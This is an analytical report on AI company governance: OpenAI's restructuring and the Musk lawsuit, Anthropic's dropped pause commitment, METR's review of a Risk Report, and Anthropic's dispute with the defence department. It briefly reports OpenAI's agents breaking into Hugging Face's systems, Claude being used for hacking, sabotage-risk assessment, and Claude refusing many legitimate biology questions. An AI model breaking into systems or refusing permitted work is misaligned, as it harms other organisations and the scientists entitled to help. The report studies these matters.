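The restructuring removed the caps on investors' profit. Under the old arrangement the non-profit was paid last, so investors might have taken nearly everything if OpenAI was only moderately successful. If OpenAI earned enough to reach all the caps, the non-profit would have received all further profit. It exchanged this claim for about a quarter of the company, regardless of how much OpenAI earns. That is probably a good trade if OpenAI becomes an ordinary large company, and a poor one if it builds the kind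 of AGI that the founders set up the non-profit to prepare for. In its September 2026 update, Not For Private Gain (2026) called the restructuring "a major loss for the public", although it welcomed the money that the non-profit could now begin to spend.

### The conditions

Without endorsing the deal, Jennings and Bonta each agreed not to object to it in return for commitments that were largely the same in both states.

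The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, as long as it keeps a special class of shares. On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the usual rule for a public benefit corporation, which lets directors balance the two.

The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the foundation. It can order the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and must be given the same information as its directors. The old board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, so this access to information may matter as much as the power to halt a release.

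The foundation must also give Bonta 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's control or mission. He can hire experts to examine the proposal at the foundation's expense. But he cannot veto the change, and would have to go to court if OpenAI went ahead over his objection.

Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's compliance with each term of the deal in early September 2026. A campaign site, *OpenAI Report Card*, did a similar check after the deal's first anniversary.

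| Condition | What outsiders knew by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| The foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors | In force, but nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board |
| The company's directors consider only the mission on safety | In the company's charter; critics doubt that OpenAI follows it |
| The safety committee can halt releases | Kolter testified that it had formally requested two delays |
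| A second director sits only on the foundation's board within a year | Paul Christiano joined about six weeks before the deadline |
| The company gives the foundation the staff and resources it needs | The agreement is secret; no sign of staff dedicated to oversight |
| The company reports publicly each year on its mission | No report by early September |

OpenAI has met the conditions that are easy to check, but the ones that would show whether the foundation really supervises the company are harder to judge. Nine of the foundation's eleven board members are also directors of the company, so they would be judging their own conduct if the board had to decide whether the company's directors were neglecting safety.

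Weissman, a critic, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory" because nothing showed that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 doesn't clearly support either side, since the non-profit did impose its will, but for only five days. Kolter's testimony is better evidence against Weissman. He said under oath that the committee had met no resistance when it asked for delays, and that its requests for more information had also delayed other models. But outsiders don't know which models these were or how long the delays lasted, so they can't tell whether the committee stopped something dangerous or only asked for a little more testing.

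The committee's members are part-time directors who depend on the company for nearly all their information. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization". Critics took this to mean he does not see oversight as the foundation's job. He was answering a question about whether the foundation employed safety researchers, so he may have meant something narrower.

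### What Musk had to prove

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, left its board in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He filed his federal suit on 5 August 2024, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*. He first asked the court to stop the conversion until it had heard the case, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused, Law360 reported in *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

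Three claims went to trial in April 2026. Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breach of charitable trust, meaning they had accepted his money for a charitable purpose and used it for something else. He also accused them of unjust enrichment, or keeping gains that in fairness they should give up. The third claim was that Microsoft had knowingly helped with the breach. Musk asked for $150 billion, to go to charity rather than to him, and for the court to remove Altman and undo OpenAI's for-profit structure.

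To win on the first claim, Musk had to show that he and the founders had created a charitable trust. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, says this depended on the founders' communications with him when they set up OpenAI. Musk had no formal contract, but he argued that OpenAI's incorporation papers recorded their agreement and that Altman and Brockman had reaffirmed it in writing. Jam Broadcasting's *What to know about the Elon Musk v Sam Altman trial* quotes one such message from 2017, in which Altman told Musk that he was still "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

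OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a non-profit forever and that Musk's gifts came without conditions. It said it had needed far more money than donors would give to compete with Google DeepMind. It also argued that Musk had known about the plans for a for-profit arm and sued because he could not control the company. In early 2018 he had proposed taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. Two law professors testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit entity. One said it had generated value for the non-profit, which CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* puts at about $200 billion.

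Altman's message is weak evidence of a permanent promise. People can be enthusiastic about a structure and abandon it two years later, and a donor who wanted a lasting condition on $38 million could have asked for one in writing. Musk's proposals of 2018 suggest that he objected less to profit than to who was in charge. But they damage Musk's case more than they strengthen OpenAI's, because a charity's directors owe their duty to the public, and one donor's willingness to commercialise the charity does not release them from it. Similarly, the professors' evidence helps to show that the charity became richer, but not whether it still steered the company towards its mission.

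### What the verdict decided

The trial lasted three weeks, much of it spent on whether Altman could be trusted. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory because Musk sought a kind of remedy that judges grant, such as the return of gains to a charity. Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims "as untimely". She said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". A written order followed on 20 May, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary that follows the court's records.

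A limitation period is the time a person has to sue after they know, or should know, that someone has wronged them. For breach of charitable trust it was three years, so Musk, who sued in August 2024, could not sue over harm from before August 2021. The cut-off was August 2022 for unjust enrichment and November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft.

OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary and its partnership with Microsoft in 2019. Musk argued that the breach came later, when OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to use GPT-4, which came out in 2023. That would mean he sued in time. But the court found that he knew, or should have known, of the shift towards profit years before he sued, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*.

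Under the verdict form, jurors had to stop once they found that a claim had been filed too late. They therefore never decided whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether anyone had breached it, or whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves unjustly. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, they also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped in any breach, or whether to accept OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself behaved badly by trying to hire away its staff.

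Both sides claimed more than the jury had found. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said that the finding confirmed the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but the jurors had not ruled on Musk's motives. Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly stolen a charity and that he had lost on a "calendar technicality". He was right that the court had not judged the merits, but time limits exist because the longer a donor waits to object, the more people he harms if he wins. By the trial, OpenAI was worth $852 billion, and investors and thousands of employees had made plans around its structure.

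The ruling binds only the parties to the case, so the public's claim remains open. California law gives the attorney general ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets. Bonta has promised not to object to the 2025 restructuring, provided OpenAI's disclosures to him omitted nothing material.

Musk immediately said he would appeal. The day after the verdict, he asked Gonzalez Rogers to enter a final judgment on the claims he had lost, because a party usually cannot appeal while other parts of a case are unfinished. Mondaq reports that by August she had not done so and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. There seem to be no reports that he had filed one by December. xAI's appeal to the Ninth Circuit that summer is in a separate case about trade secrets.

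If Musk appeals, he will have to overturn a finding of fact, which higher courts seldom do. The jury's speed may matter little on appeal. Shari Diamond, a law professor, told Bloomberg Law (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026) that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, so the judges would review Gonzalez Rogers's decision. The remaining claims are mostly about competition, including whether OpenAI and Microsoft tried to shut out rivals. Gonzalez Rogers has expressed doubts about those claims too, and has appointed a mediator.

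### Negotiation and trial compared

The attorneys general got more from OpenAI than Musk did. They could threaten to challenge the conversion, and OpenAI changed its plan before either sued. But the public did not see the documents they collected or hear anyone answer their questions. Neither office published findings on whether OpenAI had kept to its mission since 2019. California's memorandum relies on information that OpenAI "has asserted to be true and accurate", which outsiders cannot check.

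The trial, by contrast, did not change OpenAI's structure, but it produced much of what the public knows about how the conditions work. Kolter described the two delays on the witness stand. The Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Brockman revealed his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Court papers also showed that Altman held more than $2 billion in companies that did business with OpenAI, which is useful to directors who have to decide whose interests he is serving.

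OpenAI could fairly say that Musk sued only after founding a competitor, xAI. The damages would have gone to charity, but xAI would have gained from disruption to OpenAI. His motive does not make the documents less genuine, but he chose which grievances to pursue, and a rival has little reason to ask whether OpenAI's safety committee has enough staff.

The attorneys general are better placed to speak for the public, but they also have other interests. California's memorandum begins with praise for OpenAI's jobs and tax revenue, and its first condition is that OpenAI keep its headquarters in the state. California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

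Bonta still sued OpenAI in November 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. He relied on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to any business, whether or not it began as a charity. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the foundation as a defendant alongside the company. It also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, its own blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI said it had engaged constructively with his office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The 2025 memorandum had promised him quarterly meetings with senior managers and "timely information" about OpenAI's operations. If his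 allegation is true, he still had not received a full account of the company's safety failures a year later, despite those promises.

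## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in which it promised to stop training more powerful models, or to hold them back from release, whenever its safeguards were not ready. No law backed this promise, Anthropic's best-known on safety, when the company made it, whereas California's attorney general could sue OpenAI because he had laws to enforce. Anthropic withdrew the promise on 24 February 2026, having never announced a pause under it.

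### How the first policy worked

Anthropic (2023) took the idea from Paul Christiano, now an OpenAI director, and ARC Evals, a research group that later became the non-profit METR. Anthropic modelled the details loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories follow when handling dangerous germs. The policy covered only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage caused directly by an AI model. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by the harm they could do, and set safeguards for each level.

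| Level | Models | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | A chess program, or a language model from 2018 | None |
| ASL-2 | Models with early signs of dangerous abilities, such as Claude 2 | Security against opportunistic thieves; training the model to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy themselves | Security that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to defeat; no release until expert testers fail to get seriously dangerous help |
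| ASL-4 and above | To be defined before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model | To be defined at the same time |

Anthropic would pause training if its security was not ready for the next level, since a thief could misuse an unreleased model. If its security was ready but its protections against misuse were not, it could finish training but would have to delay release.

All this depended on noticing in time that a model was becoming dangerous. Anthropic measured progress in "effective compute", roughly the computing power a model would have needed without any improvement in training methods. It aimed to design tests that would give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger began, and to repeat them each time effective compute grew fourfold. If the danger began at 6 units, for example, the warning would come at 1. A model that triggered no warning just below 1 unit would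 be tested again just below 4, which would leave time to stop before it reached 6.

Anthropic promised to pause training after a test gave a warning and check whether the test had been too cautious. If it had not, training would stay paused until the company had defined the next safety level and put that level's security measures in place. If a model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down access to it and consider deleting it. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

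Anthropic wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own models to be dangerous. It could imagine loosening the rules substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments.

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said it was adopting these rules "unilaterally" and called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of them. In the terms of *Decoding Intentions*, the company was tying its hands. It also gave outsiders a fairly specific standard for judging its claim to be more careful than its rivals.

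### Revisions before 2026

Anthropic made its first large revision to the policy in October 2024. It stopped specifying tests in advance, saying that fixed tests might miss new risks, and instead required its staff to argue that each model was far enough below the thresholds. It also stopped treating an early ability to self-replicate as an automatic reason for stronger safeguards. Critics said this and later revisions weakened the policy.

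Anthropic (2026) records in its log of changes that it fell short of the first policy in several ways. It finished one round of tests three days late, left some basic techniques out of others, and did not design the tests in one field to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that none of this made its models noticeably less safe. Few outsiders could have discovered a three-day delay, so the company deserves some credit for reporting it. But it dealt with the lateness partly by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that short deadlines led to rushed work.

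The same revision widened the exception for competitors. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces the exception's history in a footnote. Anthropic could previously loosen its rules only in response to a rogue state or an imminent catastrophe. From October 2024, it could also lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then make a case to the US government for regulation.

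In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of threats it promised to defend against under its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders, and any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor. It activated its ASL-3 protections for the first time that month, just after relaxing part of the standard they had to meet.

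### What version 3.0 changed

In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separated what it will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table compares this version with the earlier texts, mainly the version it replaced, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025).

| Subject | Earlier text | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause training or delay release | No general promise to do either |
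| Careless rivals | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency (2023); a possible reason to lower safeguards (from October 2024) | The reason Anthropic gives for not promising to meet the industry standard alone |
| Models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by foreign states | Required once a model could dramatically speed up AI progress | Recommended to the whole industry |
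| Models that could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher | Anthropic must make a written case that it has dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own | No such threshold |
| More dangerous models in the future | A higher ASL, with its own safeguards | A recommendation that developers make a "strong argument" that their models are safe |

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead and good evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The second is when all the competitors at the same level can show that they have contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic will then wait until it is at least as safe as they are. Both promises cover only "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

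Both promises no longer apply if even one careless rival is near the frontier, because Anthropic then has neither a clear lead nor uniformly careful competitors. Yet Anthropic's founders gave this situation as their reason for building AI. It is also likely to be the usual situation if, as Dario Amodei says, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic may still choose to wait, as Amodei said it would when he announced the six-week delay in training, but the policy rarely requires it to.

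The new version also drops radiological and nuclear weapons from the listed risks, and its governance commitments include no plan to pay for a pause. It adds a promise to try to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better and no more expensive, but does not commit Anthropic to delaying a model in the meantime.

Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with more disclosure. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend), safeguards and policy. One is to keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development. Anthropic calls these public goals, "not hard commitments", and promises to grade its own progress openly. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, covers all of its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. Anthropic must use it to estimate the risk that remains after its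 safeguards and explain why the benefits justify that risk.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each Risk Report, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally see it afterwards. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because rivals pose similar dangers, the board and the Trust must approve the report first. The report must also describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and press for regulation. An outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information readers need to judge the risk.

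Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026.

- **Version 3.1** (2 April) made explicit that Anthropic was free to pause even when the policy did not require it.
- **Version 3.2** (29 April) let the Trust request an outside review and gave it a say over who carries it out.
- **Version 3.3** (26 May) changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.
- **Version 3.4** took effect on 8 July.

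The change to the weapons threshold deserves more attention than it gets in the log. In February the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" a moderately well-funded team of experts. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covered only models that could stand in for a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds. A model could give a team a lot of help without replacing such a person, so the new threshold looks harder to reach. Anthropic said the new threshold tracked the danger better. Version 3.4 also keeps the statement that Anthropic cannot commit on its own to the industry standard.

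### Whether the policy allowed the change

Under the RSP's own terms, Anthropic had been free since 2023 to amend it with the approval of its board, after consulting the Trust, and it had published each new version. The first version led readers to expect that most updates would be "incremental", but it didn't rule out a large one.

Oliver Habryka, who had exposed Anthropic's non-disparagement agreements, objected that a company has not committed to pausing if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes. He thought a pause had always depended on whether Anthropic's leaders considered it a good idea when the time came. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, replied that revising the policy was hard. He had begun to argue for the new approach in February 2025 and needed a year to get it adopted.

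The year's delay shows that the amendment procedure had some effect. But everyone who could block the change worked for Anthropic or had a role in its governance, and most outsiders learned of it when Anthropic (2026) announced it on the day it took effect. Requiring a few months' notice before any loosening of the rules would have been a small burden on the company and given employees, customers and legislators time to object.

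### Whether the change was wise

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger from AI depends on what all developers do. It says that if one company pauses development to build safeguards while others carry on, the least careful developers will determine how fast AI advances, and the company that paused will no longer be able to do useful safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who had served as Responsible Scaling Officer, told TIME that stopping would help nobody if competitors went ahead.

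Karnofsky thinks the old promise was also doing harm inside the company. Models were likely to reach the next thresholds within about two years, and he saw no way to secure them against foreign intelligence services by then without pausing, perhaps for years. Staff therefore had an incentive to conclude that a model had not reached a threshold, whatever the evidence. Anthropic's own log partly supports this. On 10 February 2026 the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it abolished the threshold, and critics can fairly say that it did so shortly before a model would have crossed it. Crossing it would not have forced a pause, but Anthropic would have had to make the written case about the model's goals.

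Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would come at the right moment. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer show that the risk was low, but nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused on such evidence might look alarmist and encourage its rivals. He believes goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, and cites the ASL-3 requirement to stop users from tricking models into helping with weapons. To meet it, many departments worked together on protections that he thinks Anthropic would not otherwise have built. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so his household had a great deal to lose from a pause. His account of how staff behaved is still valuable because few people were as close to the work.

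The worked example in the opening section can be used to test the argument about competitors. In that example, the risk of catastrophe was 10% if a rival led, Anthropic had a one in four chance of leading, and its presence added half a percentage point to the risk by speeding up the race. Suppose that a pause would take Anthropic out of the race, removing both its chance of leading and the added half point. The risk would then be 10%. If Anthropic carries on without the safeguards it once thought necessary, and the risk when it leads is 7%, the total is 0.25 × 7 + 0.75 × 10 + 0.5, or 9.75%, so carrying on is better. If the risk when it leads is 9%, the total is 10.25%, and it should stop. The break-even point is 8%, so in this example carrying on is better only if Anthropic's own risk stays more than two points below its rivals', even though its safeguards have fallen behind.

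Some critics argue that a company is careful because of what it does, so one that drops its restraints to keep up with a reckless rival can no longer call itself careful. Others fear that regulators will treat the weaker policy as normal, since legislators tend to require what companies already do. Karnofsky himself has noticed that tendency in policy discussions.

Habryka's complaint is that in 2023, people worried about AI had to choose between directly asking governments to slow it down and building a system of conditional promises, and most of their money and talent went into the promises. He and Karnofsky disagree about whether governments would have listened. If Habryka is right, the RSP's drawbacks include the loss of whatever those people would otherwise have achieved, which nobody can measure.

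Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but later changed their minds. They stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place and weakened only its promises of stronger safeguards in the future. That is accurate, but those future safeguards were meant for the most dangerous models. Williams and Freund considered whether Anthropic should keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and invoke the exception for careless rivals, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last option because a company relying on the exception would be tempted to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small.

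Their argument depends heavily on their earlier belief that Anthropic was unlikely to really pause. If the promise was empty, dropping it loses little and makes Anthropic more honest. But they accept that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger, so if there was a fair chance that Anthropic would have kept its promise, the public lost a warning as well as a safeguard. They think a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to unacceptable risk and then justifies release will not provoke the same reaction as a pause would have. They also argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should press harder for regulation.

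### What staff, recruits and the public had been told

Even when a company changes a policy lawfully and wisely, it may have given people a false idea of how firm the policy was. Anthropic's published statements made the promise to pause sound firm. In 2023 it wrote that it expected its most immediate commitments to be "difficult, binding constraints". Anthropic said in its announcement that year that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety fell behind. The May 2025 version of the RSP opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The exception for careless rivals was in a footnote.

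Karnofsky had by then been arguing for three months that the approach should change. Companies cannot announce every internal proposal, and the old policy was still in force. But someone who took a job at Anthropic that summer because of the pause commitment was relying on a promise that Karnofsky, who was working on it full-time, wanted to abandon.

Habryka reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company, like Odysseus tied to the mast. He had been asking them about an earlier promise he believed Anthropic had made not to push forward AI capabilities. By his account, many denied that Anthropic had made such a promise and contrasted it with the RSP, which they called an explicit commitment that he should hold them to. Some said the policy would change as the company learned more, but none said it depended on what competitors did.

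This account of private conversations comes from one man, a persistent critic of the company, who named none of the speakers. Karnofsky, whom Habryka exempts from the charge, said he could not recall hearing such assurances and had seen surprisingly few details of who had promised what to whom. The best-known example, a statement by one employee, is also disputed. The employee says he was explaining what the policy required at the time, not promising that it would stay the same.

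Even so, Habryka's account is plausible, because what he says he heard is close to what Anthropic was publishing. The employees who said it had probably read the policy and believed it. His account also suggests that the promise was useful in arguments, because staff could deflect a complaint about one commitment by pointing to another. It cannot establish how many people joined or supported Anthropic because of the promise. Letters to recruits or interview notes would be better evidence.

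Karnofsky has conceded part of the point, writing that he never thought unilateral commitments were a good idea and that he wished the first RSP had not given so strong an impression of being one. Williams and Freund conclude that many people took the pause commitment as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. The fairest charge is therefore that Anthropic let a misunderstanding that benefited it stand for more than two years.

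If audiences forgive a broken rule more readily than a loosened one, as Huppert and colleagues found, Anthropic may have damaged its reputation more by announcing an exception to its promise than it would have by breaking the promise. Announcing the exception was more honest than keeping the promise on paper until it became inconvenient, but the company had already benefited from people believing the promise.

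### METR's review of a Risk Report

Under version 3.0, Anthropic asks outsiders to rely on its own account of its risks, so the quality of that account matters more than it did under the old policy. Anthropic published the first Risk Report in February 2026, and METR (2026) reviewed its section on automated research, although the policy did not yet require a review. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field.

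Anthropic reasoned that a model unable to do the job of an entry-level AI researcher could not automate research in other dangerous fields either. Opus 4.6 scored too well on most of the company's autonomy tests for them to rule out that it could do that job, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in the survey.

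The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. Even a unanimous "Unlikely" could therefore not show that the chance was very low. METR suggested adding an answer for less than 1%, or letting people write in any figure.

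Five of the 16 had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the people who had given the reassuring answer. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But following up on only one kind of answer can bias a survey, whatever the intention. Anthropic also told staff in the survey's title and introduction that it would help decide whether the model needed a higher safety level, which may have encouraged cautious employees to give the convenient answer.

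METR doubted that people can judge such matters well. In its earlier randomised trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

It also found gaps in the reasoning. Anthropic gave no argument for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields, and it assumed that danger would come only with full automation. If AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, progress could still speed up enough to cause the harm Anthropic feared. Better survey questions would not have fixed this, because the survey was about the wrong threshold.

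METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested so and the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. METR's separate *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, was less critical of the presentation and found the evidence generally clear. The survey's faults may therefore not be typical of everything Anthropic publishes about risk.

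The review was a limited check on the company. Anthropic chose what private material to share, and a confidentiality agreement gave it the power to veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and it allowed METR to say throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had suppressed the result. METR wants to limit this power in future to removing sensitive details. The review took nine weeks, from 6 March to 8 May, and people were using the model the whole time.

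METR prepared a second version of its review on the assumption that Anthropic would correct its description of the survey. The policy required no other response. The version in force until February required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. Under version 3.0, even if METR found that Anthropic's evidence did not support its conclusion, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decided what to do next.

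## Anthropic's costly choices and its lobbying record

After Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, outsiders had to judge how careful it was mainly by its choices. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, posted a list of nine choices by Anthropic that made him ask what kind of company it was. Dario Amodei replied with a list of things Anthropic had done for safety over the past year, which he said had been very costly to the business. Mowshowitz published the exchange in his newsletter.

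### The two lists

The replies below follow Mowshowitz's summary of Amodei's answer.

| Calvin's criticism | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|
| A team designing Anthropic's own chips | Ordinary business, begun before he called for a slower pace |
| Deals for $500 billion of computing power | Ordinary business |
| Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks | Ordinary business |
| Heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research | Ordinary business |
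| The dropped commitment to pause | Needed for flexibility |
| A second, weaker safety framework written for legal compliance, with no binding rules on models used inside the company | Needed for flexibility |
| A letter to Congress about hacking by Claude, which Anthropic later corrected | Could have been handled better |
| The comment "you can't do safety from second place" | Could have been handled better |
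| A draft federal bill that would override parts of state law | Could have been handled better |

Amodei agreed that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes, though he implied that a company making hard decisions should expect a few. He said many of the others resulted from trying to lead a race to the top.

His answer on the first four items is weak. He argues for slowing down because AI has begun to help build its own successors too quickly, and the third and fourth items describe Anthropic doing that. It hardly matters that the work began before his essay if it continued afterwards. Mowshowitz found a business plan in Anthropic's prospectus that depends on "closing the loop", his term for recursive self-improvement, and a warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it.

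The lists also bear on different questions. A sacrifice is evidence of what Anthropic's leaders care about, while chips and computing power affect how fast the whole field moves. A company with sincere leaders can still add more risk by speeding up the race than it removes by being careful, as the worked example in the opening section showed. Amodei said his list "far outweighs" Calvin's, but even a long record of sacrifice would not settle whether Anthropic makes the world safer.

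His list does help in judging whether the company is sincere. Readers can weigh each item by what Anthropic gave up, what it gained, and whether a less careful company would have done the same.

Anthropic does well on these questions with its biological safeguards. Amodei wrote that Claude refuses so many biology questions that researchers joke about it, and that competitors sometimes advertise their models as more permissive. The refusals put Anthropic at a disadvantage whenever they turn away a scientist with a legitimate question, and any biologist can confirm them by using Claude. The filters also protect the company from the scandal of helping someone make a weapon, but its competitors have the same reason for caution and, by his account, chose looser rules.

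Anthropic's policy on China is harder to interpret. The company refuses to sell to businesses under Chinese control, even through third countries, and supports limits on exporting chips to China. Amodei said the policy had lost the company business and caused trouble with partners it depends on. But export limits also hold back Chinese competitors, so an American developer might support them without caring about safety.

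### The refusal of February 2026

Anthropic took its largest risk in its dispute with the US defence department. In July 2025 the department gave it a contract worth up to $200 million, and the military came to use Claude on classified networks. Anthropic kept two uses out of the agreement: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts. The department said it did not want Claude for either purpose, but that a supplier should not decide how the military could lawfully use a product.

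On 24 February, the day Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the department's terms. The department threatened to cancel the contract and to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label intended for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. It also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to force Anthropic to cooperate. Amodei pointed out that officials were calling Claude both a danger to national security and essential to it.

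He refused on 26 February. He argued that AI could combine scattered facts about a person into a full picture of their life, and that the law had not caught up with this. He also thought current models were too unreliable to control weapons alone. He did not rule out fully autonomous weapons forever, and he offered to help the department make them more reliable. Anthropic was therefore defending two narrow limits while allowing a wide range of other military work.

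The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, which might have cut Anthropic off from the cloud companies that supply its computing power. The formal notice in March was narrower. Amodei said it applied only to the use of Claude in work on defence contracts.

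Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two statutes. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked one designation and Trump's order. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. In April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Together, the rulings allowed Anthropic to work for civilian agencies but kept it out of defence contracts. Neither was a final decision on whether the government had acted lawfully.

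OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of Hegseth's deadline. Sam Altman said it contained the same two limits, but OpenAI had accepted the principle that the department could use its technology for any lawful purpose. It relied on existing law and its own technical controls to enforce the limits. After an outcry, Altman admitted the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added explicit wording against surveillance of Americans.

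The contract was a small loss for a company earning revenue at a rate of about $14 billion a year. The designation was far more dangerous. Anthropic's finance chief told the court that the government's actions could cost the company several billion dollars in 2026. Hegseth had made the threat before Amodei answered, so Amodei knew roughly what he was risking. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei wrote that the company's stance "could have seriously damaged the company's future".

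The public responded favourably. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the day after the deadline, and Anthropic reported record numbers of new users. By April its annual rate of revenue had passed $30 billion. Most of its income came from businesses, many of which bought Claude to write software, so the refusal probably explains only a small part of that growth.

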